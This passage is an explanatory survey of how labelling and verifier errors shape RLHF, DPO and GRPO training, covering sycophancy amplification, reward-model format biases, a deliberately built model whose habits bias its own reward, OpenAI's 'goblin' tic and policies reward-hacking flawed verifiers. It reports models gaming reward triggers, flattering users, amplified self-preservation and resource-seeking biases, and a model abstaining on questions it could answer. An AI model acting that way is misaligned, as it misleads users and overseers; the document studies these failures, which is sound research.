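DPO doesn't avoid the effect, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives its training objective from the same optimal policy.

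### Why random errors do less damage

Random flips shrink the better response's lead without reversing it, as in the earlier example with one flipped label in five. In general, a flip rate of ρ changes the probability g that y₁ wins to

g̃ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · g

Flipping fewer than 50% of the labels keeps the better response ahead but weakens what the policy learns. With 20% of labels flipped, a lead of 1 point becomes 0.57. At β = 0.5, a policy that initially gave the better response 50% of the time would then give it 76% of the time instead of 88%. Lowering β to about 0.28 would bring it back to 88%.

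Flipped labels shrink large leads more than small ones. With a fifth of the labels flipped, no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no lead can exceed 1.39 points. An excellent answer and a good one can therefore end up with similar leads over a bad one, though the excellent answer still ranks higher.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that randomly flipping fewer than 50% of the labels doesn't change which reward function fits them best, provided the training objective is a symmetric loss. In a symmetric loss, the penalties for a label and for its opposite always add up to the same constant, so random flips only rescale the training error and add a constant to it.

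The ordinary DPO objective lacks this property, but it can still tolerate random flips. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons between responses described by 10 or 50 numerical features, with up to 40% of labels flipped at random. When the features follow a normal distribution, random flips don't bias the relative weights that DPO estimates for the features. They affect only the estimate's scale and calibration. The paper contrasts random flips with flips that depend on the features.

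No value of β can fix that second kind of error. Where the worse, longer answer scores 0.1 points higher, it does so at every β, so changing β only affects how often the policy gives that answer.

### Which behaviours training amplifies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks. With β as the KL weight (they use the letter for its inverse), the share of responses to a prompt that have the feature changes by

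p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over responses with and without the feature, and Z is the average over all responses. For the length example at β = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × (57.7 − 1) / 29.3 = 0.48, which is the rise from 50% to 98%.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the starting policy always or never shows the feature. If a model never agrees with a particular false claim, the reward cannot amplify that agreement, so a starting policy that assigns high probability to correct answers has some protection.

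Comparing average scores can give the wrong prediction of what training will do, because the kind of response with the higher average score can have the lower average of exp(r/β). In an invented example, half of the starting responses correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of them score 0 while 1% score 5. Corrections therefore average 1 point and agreeing responses 0.05. At β = 1, training lowers the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 48%. At β = 0.5, it raises that share to 97%, because the smaller β gives much more weight to the few responses that score 5.

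When optimisation is weak, the averages are enough, and Shapira and colleagues trace the gap between them to the labels. The only pairs that matter are those in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the error. For each, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators' preferences, the reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

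Whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on how strongly annotators prefer one over the other in each pair, as well as on how many pairs have a majority for each. For example, if annotators pick agreement 55% of the time on nine mixed pairs and 5% of the time on a tenth, the nine pairs contribute log-odds of 0.2 each and the tenth contributes −2.9. The average is slightly negative, so the reward favours correction.

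Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or an unfounded challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

An experiment with best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The sign of the gap predicted the direction of change, though best-of-N only selects responses and does not train the policy. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its predecessor, even though the reward favoured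 correction on most prompts. This is one before-and-after comparison, and the theory allows for it, since large increases in sycophancy on a minority of prompts can outweigh small decreases elsewhere.

### How few biased labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues traced a bias from the labels to the reward model to the policy. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, kept pairs with a clear difference in score, and removed every example that contained the format under study. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred response contained a list and the other was the same response without it.

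A reward model trained without the added pairs preferred lists in 51% of test pairs that differed only in whether they used a list. When the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, apparently about a hundred pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% it was 77.5%, and at 1.4% it was 79.5%. For bold text, a 0.7% share of added pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

These percentages make the effect look more alarming than it is, because a share of the whole dataset is the wrong measure. A reward model learns the value of lists from pairs in which one response has a list and the other doesn't. Zhang and colleagues had removed all the natural pairs of this kind, so the model learned about lists only from the pairs they added, which always favoured the list. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of natural pairs of this kind would dilute a hundred biased ones. The experiment is a better guide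 to rare features, such as an unusual word, for which a dataset may hold only a hundred informative pairs.

The same team then used the reward models to train policies based on Llama 3 8B. DPO at β = 0.1 increased the use of bold text and lists with every reward model, including the one trained without biased pairs. PPO and a version of DPO that collected new responses in three rounds increased both formats more than ordinary DPO did on the same number of prompts. After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, the three-round version was already as biased as ordinary DPO trained on all of them.

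Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, because a policy that keeps generating new responses can find more responses that the reward model overrates. A weaker KL penalty may also have contributed. PPO started with a KL weight of 0.01, a tenth of the value for DPO, and the three-round version replaced the reference policy after each round, so the penalty no longer kept the model close to its original behaviour.

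### *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: tracing biases to training data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same link in reward models that developers already use. It tested five features: length, structure (lists), technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

The test needs two answers that differ in only one feature. GPT-4o first wrote an answer, then rewrote it to add the feature, for example with the instruction to make it longer and change nothing else. A second rewrite removed the feature. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so both answers contain any side effects of rewriting, which might otherwise be mistaken for an effect of length or jargon.

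The researchers made 100 such pairs per feature and collected three human judgments on each. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which a model's choice differs from the human majority. It averaged 39.4% for four reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

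Miscalibration was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, and lowest for structure, at about 13%. The reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them at a similar rate, so this preference is hardly a bias. The models preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 48%, compared with 21% for people.

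Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) as judges. The models chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Shapira and colleagues see their own analysis as support for AI feedback, because rules or model oversight might avoid the biases of human annotators, but these three judges would have made sycophancy worse.

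The findings on vagueness and jargon are better supported than those on length and sycophancy, because the human majorities are not equally reliable. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the share of unanimous votes can be calculated from it. For length, that share is only 16%. Three raters choosing between the two answers at random would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if they could also declare a tie, as they could here. The human verdicts on length were therefore little better than chance, as were those on sycophancy, and even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with many of them.

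To find where the preferences came from, the team examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, whose labels the paper describes as human. When only one response had a list, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the calculation above, even 54.4% would take a policy from 50% to 85% at β = 0.1.

On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12). Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models magnify small imbalances in their training data. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not train a reward model on balanced data for comparison. Zhang's experiment provides the missing causal evidence for lists and bold text.

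Magnification may not fully explain the jargon figures. The training labels favoured jargon, yet people disliked it when nothing else in the answer changed. This may be because, in ordinary data, technical terms often appear in answers by more capable writers, so labels that reward the better answers also reward the jargon.

### A repair with side effects

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing response, and kept the original verdict. This gave the reward models more examples in which the losing response had the feature. They used 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature, and added some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features.

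Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results differed greatly between features. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

| Feature | Unanimous human votes | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 57% | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
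| Jargon | 32% | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 16% | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 22% | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | 42% | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The paper attributes the apparent deterioration for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection. The original models' preference for sycophantic answers was slightly weaker than people's, and their preference for lists was about the same, so a correction that always reduces the preference for a feature reduced it too much. Anyone who uses this method first needs to know how much people like the feature.

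When the team trained the reward models on new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for jargon fell from 48% to about 23%, close to the 21% for humans. Their preference for longer answers fell from 60% to 45%, still well above the 34% for humans. The team tested only the reward models, so we don't know how much a policy trained with the corrected ones would improve.

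### *Alignment Tampering*: when a bias accompanies quality

An unbiased annotator's labels can still bias the trained model. The model being trained usually writes the responses that the annotator compares, so it determines which features appear together. If its better responses share an irrelevant habit, an annotator who rewards quality also rewards the habit. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model with this flaw. Although the title suggests intent, a model can reinforce a habit this way without intending to.

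In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of response to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind was accurate, safe and full of the word "AI". The other was unhelpful, told the user to do something harmful, and did not mention AI. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the best response contained "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1%.

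When GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its labels scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, by an average of 0.61 points. A developer who tested only GPT-4.1 would have expected the reward model to be biased against the keyword.

Before further training, the policy used the keyword in 19.4% of its responses to a general set of prompts. After PPO or DPO, it used the keyword in all of them. The PPO result is less surprising given that the KL weight was only 0.001. At that value, a reward lead of 0.61 points multiplies the odds by e^610, so the penalty barely constrained the policy. DPO reached the same rate with the more common value of 0.1. Best-of-16 sampling, a much weaker form of optimisation, raised the rate from 20% to 60%.

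The researchers repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine more serious biases, and all nine grew. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), three were brand promotion (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were goals that could help an AI system achieve other goals (self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning). They did not report PPO or DPO results for these biases.

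People showed the same bias as GPT-4.1. Twenty crowdworkers each picked the best and worst of four responses to each of 50 prompts. In 36.05% of the 993 usable cases, only the best response contained the keyword, and in 1.31% only the worst did. Human labels would therefore have passed on the bias too.

In further experiments, best-of-16 selection raised the keyword's rate from 11.0% to 33.2% when the responses containing it were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were no better. Four independent reward models rated the response with the keyword lower in matched pairs, but selecting with them still increased the keyword's rate because the tampered policy produced few good responses without it. A better annotator can't solve this problem, since choosing the better response is the right decision each time.

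The labels can also carry the bias to a different model, but the effect is much weaker. Hahm and colleagues used PPO to train two models without the built-in flaw against reward models trained on the biased labels. Use of the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. If these rates come from the same 500 prompts as the main experiments, chance could almost account for the Llama result. In another test, they mixed biased pairs into an ordinary dataset, and the bias grew clearly when these pairs made up 5% of the data.

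### What mitigation cost

Every countermeasure that reduced use of the keyword also reduced the gain in quality, measured as the win rate against the starting policy. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist irrelevant features. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the trained policy reached a win rate above 90% but used the keyword in every response. With InfoRM, which discards information that doesn't help to predict the label, the policy used the keyword in 59% of responses and had a win rate of 64%. With RRM, which adds training pairs that mix responses from different prompts, it used the keyword in 67% of responses and had a win rate of 70%. None of the three helped in best-of-N sampling.

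They also tried collecting new labels on the trained policy's responses and refitting the reward model. Little changed in the second and third rounds, but by the fifth the keyword spread much more slowly. By then both responses contained it in 64.5% of pairs, up from 3.1%, and a reward model can't learn to favour it from such pairs. The win rate also rose more slowly.

This trade-off partly reflects how the researchers built the model. They had taught it almost no good responses without the keyword, so when it used the keyword less, its answers usually got worse. The condition in which quality and keyword were unrelated suggests that a more direct remedy is to include good responses without the habit, for example from another model, among those the annotator compares.

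Detection was also difficult. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 responses per prompt and checked whether these formed two distinct clusters with different rewards, but 56% of the flagged prompts were false alarms. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether such strong links between quality and an unwanted habit arise in normal training.

### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless version of this process occurred in OpenAI's commercial models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) explains why the models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

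In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI first noticed that ChatGPT was using "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

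A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where the words appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone could not explain why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score outputs containing either word higher. OpenAI does not say how much higher.

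OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given high rewards for creature metaphors. *Alignment Tampering* suggests a slightly different explanation, that responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways and been rewarded for that. The comparison OpenAI describes held the task constant but not the tone, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the policy would learn to write about goblins.

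The habit also spread to prompts where the reward never applied. OpenAI tracked training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. This can happen because a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others. Under the exact formula, a reward on one set of prompts would leave the optimal policy for all other prompts unchanged.

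The tic probably spread further because OpenAI trains models partly on text that earlier models wrote. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were relevant.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But training of GPT-5.5 had begun before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against talking about creatures to the Codex prompt.

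The public learned of the problem through that instruction. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it appeared twice in a file that OpenAI posted on GitHub as part of the open-source release of Codex's command-line tool. Willison (2026), a software blogger, quoted the instruction on 28 April. It told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

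The post does not state what computed the Nerdy reward, so the incident is not a confirmed case of biased AI feedback. The reward could have come from a language model following written criteria, a reward model trained on human preferences, or something else. Some kind of model seems likely, because a simple program could hardly judge whether a response is playful and wise.

The case still shows how hard such a bias can be to detect. Nearly half a year passed between the first measurement and the explanation, even though the sign was a single odd word that was easily counted. OpenAI notes that no evaluation score fell and no training metric spiked. A slightly more flattering tone or a little less willingness to disagree would be much harder to notice, and a developer could not find it by searching for a word.

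## When do labelling errors only slow training, and when do they ruin it?

No evaluation score fell while OpenAI's models were picking up the word "goblin" from a faulty reward. Other faulty rewards have stopped a model from learning its task or destroyed skills it already had. These outcomes are easiest to study with verifiers, because researchers can compare each mark a verifier gives with an answer key.

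### Random errors and Youden's J

Two rates describe how often a verifier errs. The true positive rate is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The difference between them is Youden's J:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At J = 0, a verifier accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate, so its marks carry no information about which responses are correct. Below zero, it accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones.

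J matters because of how developers usually train with verifiers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy generates several responses to the same prompt and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

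Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, so J = 0.6, and half of the policy's responses are correct. The average reward is then 0.6. Before the division, correct responses average 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 and wrong ones 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, a gap of 0.6. With a perfect verifier, the averages would be +0.5 and −0.5, a gap of 1. Subtracting the average removes the reward that both kinds of response receive anyway and leaves a gap equal to J, whatever share of the responses is correct.

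Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second effect, which does depend on the share of correct responses. The noisy verifier leaves 61% of the signal that a perfect one would give when half of the responses are correct, but only 38% when a tenth are. The same error rates therefore slow learning more on hard problems.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the share of wrong responses, w, over the course of training:

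dw/dt = −η · (J / s) · w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the policy gives both correct and wrong responses, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues call this change at zero a phase transition. When J is positive, random noise affects how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome.

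They tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs with different amounts of random error in the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. However, the theory assumes unlimited training time, and real runs are finite, so errors can lower the final accuracy even when J is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the figures for J = 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

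The equation may explain why false positives do more damage than false negatives at the same J. When a tenth of the responses are correct and J is 0.3, a verifier that makes only false negatives gives a normalised gap of 1.76, and one that makes only false positives gives 0.68. When nine tenths are correct, the two figures swap. The Python problems were hard for this model, so its share of correct responses during training stayed in the range where false positives do more damage.

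Verifiers in use are well above the threshold, at least before training. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones (J ≈ 0.90). A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (J ≈ 0.50). If these errors were random, training with the language model would be slower but would still move in the right direction.

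### Correcting for the noise

A developer who knows both error rates can remove random noise on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two ways to do it. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − false positive rate) / J

In the example above, an accepted response now gets 1.17 instead of 1, and a rejected one gets −0.5 instead of 0. Correct responses average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. But dividing by J also multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1/J², which is 2.8 at J = 0.6 and 100 at J = 0.1.

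This correction has no effect if it is applied before GRPO normalizes the rewards. GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns 1.17 and −0.5 into the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after that step.

Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which is 0.1 in the example. It gives accepted responses a weight of +0.1 and rejected ones a weight of −0.9. The average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for correct responses and 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6 for wrong ones. On average, training lowers the probability of wrong responses, and correct ones gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

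To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected responses. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, and the small model classifies 5 of 60 sampled rejections as correct. At that rate, about 50 of the 600 rejected responses are correct, so the checker wrongly rejects about 50 of 450 correct responses, a false negative rate of 11%. The estimate assumes that every accepted response is correct and that the small model makes no mistakes.

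Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the format of the answer. Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Both corrections assume that every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted and every correct one equally likely to be rejected. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers break this assumption, in which case the formulas correct only for the average error. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

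### How much random noise is harmless?

Studies differ widely on how much labelling errors harm training. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random and measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Zhu and Kang (2026) call noisy data "destructive" in their paper's title. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible, because the experiments differ in the kind of noise and in the training set-up.

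The KL penalty is one such difference. Rad and colleagues' claim that noise leaves the final result unchanged holds only without the penalty. With it, the optimal policy's odds of a correct response are the starting odds multiplied by exp(J/β). At β = 0.2, a policy that starts out 20% correct ends at 97% with a perfect verifier (J = 1) but at 83% with J = 0.6, however long it trains. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data. They also left out clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

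The effect of errors also depends on how they are spread over responses. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all rewards in up to 15% of groups, results stayed within 2 points of the noise-free result. Reversing only 10% of individual rewards lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that many groups contain only correct or only wrong responses. Such a group provides no training signal because all its rewards are the same, and they remain the same if all of them are reversed. Reversing a single reward creates a false contrast, for example by penalising a correct response. When 10% of individual rewards are reversed, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one reversed reward.

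Zhu and Kang tested non-random noise by replacing reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. This lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. The forward correction did not help with this noise, even when it used the true error rates.

Some results don't fit the theory, however it is interpreted. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have learned nothing from random rewards, but it gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

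One explanation for the Qwen result is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gain to clipping or to the strength of the model, and the question is still open. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so published estimates of noise tolerance may be too high for other models.

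### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The policy can't cause or avoid random errors, so their rates stay constant during training, but the rates of systematic errors can change as the policy learns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to an otherwise perfect verifier and compared the results in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, each using 64 new questions with four responses per question. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier. Because a program can compute every correct answer, they could measure true accuracy and both error rates at every step.

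The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None (perfect verifier) | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
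| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the runs with labelling errors into three outcomes. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up nearly as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls well below that level. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, in the worst case to almost zero.

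Random noise and systematic false negatives slowed training. OLMo reached only 80.0% with random rejections, which is a rather large shortfall for a delay, but 500 steps may have been too few for it to catch up. When the verifier rejected a common equation format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

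The plateaus reflect less learning than they appear to. Before any training, Qwen scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its answers with less randomness, so a trained score of 64.3% may reflect little new arithmetic ability. The error rates show why training stalled. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so comparing the responses in a group no longer gave the model a training signal.

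The main patterns held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. But they all come from one arithmetic task, and the verifier flaws tested were far simpler than those of a real verifier.

### Why "Certainly" gave a plateau and "python" a collapse

The two flaws differ only in the word, and a policy could exploit either by adding that word to an otherwise normal answer. With "Certainly", the policy did roughly this, opening with "Certainly!" and then working through the sum, mostly correctly.

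With "python", the model also learned to write Python-like code for the sum and then make up the output, because it could not run the code. For the sum above it gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637. The verifier accepted this, so training reinforced the made-up outputs as well as the word.

Nobody could have predicted this failure from J alone. The verifier with the "python" flaw accepted every correct answer, so its true positive rate was 100% and J could never fall below zero. By Rad and colleagues' equation, training could at worst stall. But the equation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. This verifier always passed one kind of wrong answer, so the policy produced more of that kind and stopped producing the step-by-step working that had led to correct answers.

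Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to predict which triggers do this. They calculate each response's advantage from the true rewards instead of the verifier's, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. In a group of four responses, two of them correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The trigger's conditional advantage is then +1 if it appears only in the two correct responses, 0 if it appears in one correct and one wrong response, and −1 if it appears only in the two wrong ones.

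They then repeated the experiment with about sixty three-word phrases, training a separate OLMo model for each. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. The table shows four of them.

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Uses the phrase in correct working |
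| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Uses the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Answers correctly without the phrase |

Triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse if they were frequent. If they were rare, they tended to disappear, and the policy then learned as if the verifier had no flaw. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau.

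Rad and colleagues' theory suggests why a policy would drop a phrase that guarantees a reward. When several kinds of response earn the full reward, the one that was most common at the start crowds out the others. Correct answers also earn the full reward, so they can crowd out a rare trigger phrase that has no other advantage.

The same flaw can therefore harm one policy and leave another unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python", so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. But accepting near misses harmed it more than the base models, and the model collapsed at every tolerance tested except the tightest, 0.01%.

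How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the flaw. A wrong "python" answer gets the same reward as a correct answer if the trigger always works, but only half as much on average if it works 50% of the time.

When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, the plateaus became delays, but the "python" collapse stopped only when they used it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

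### A smaller error region can do more harm

A verifier that accepts answers less than 10% off will accept wrong answers both above and below the right one. Egashira and colleagues changed such a verifier to accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a lower false positive rate at the start, but both models, OLMo in particular, ended up worse than with the original verifier.

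Suppose the right answer is 100. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small arithmetic errors does best to aim for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, an answer slightly below 100 earns no reward, so 105 is a safer target. The second verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, but it rewards consistent overestimation.

### False negatives that do lasting damage

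Egashira and colleagues' policies got around false negatives because they had another way to give the right answer. The researchers note that a policy can't learn from a domain where the verifier rejects every answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a worse case. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or to abstain. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with this judge refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind.

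Rephrasing couldn't help the policy in this task because the judge rejected the fact itself, so the only alternative was to abstain. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the loss. Isolated errors spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the model memorised that answer for that question only.

### Why J measured at the start misleads

A verifier might judge every answer correctly, except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in 1% of wrong answers, the false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. If the policy learns to use the phrase in half of its wrong answers, J falls to 0.5, and if it uses the phrase in all of them, J falls to 0, even though the verifier has not changed. A developer who checked 300 wrong answers before training would expect to see three false positives and would have a 5% chance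 of seeing none.

Whether the policy finds such a loophole depends on how often it produces the trigger and how often the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines the two into exposure, the number of rewarded trigger responses per training step. A policy exploited a deliberately flawed judge at a total exposure of around 300 rewarded responses. With 256 responses per step, four fifths of them wrong, a trigger in 1% of wrong answers would earn about two rewards per step at first. If the rate held, it would earn about 600 over 300 steps. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that the trigger could also fade, depending on its conditional advantage, so a small initial error rate doesn't prove that training is either safe or in danger.

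Several experiments with real judges ended in collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept answers beginning with a phrase typical of reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on the same mathematics data collapsed, mostly into empty responses, so chance can determine whether a policy learns to exploit a loophole in the judge.

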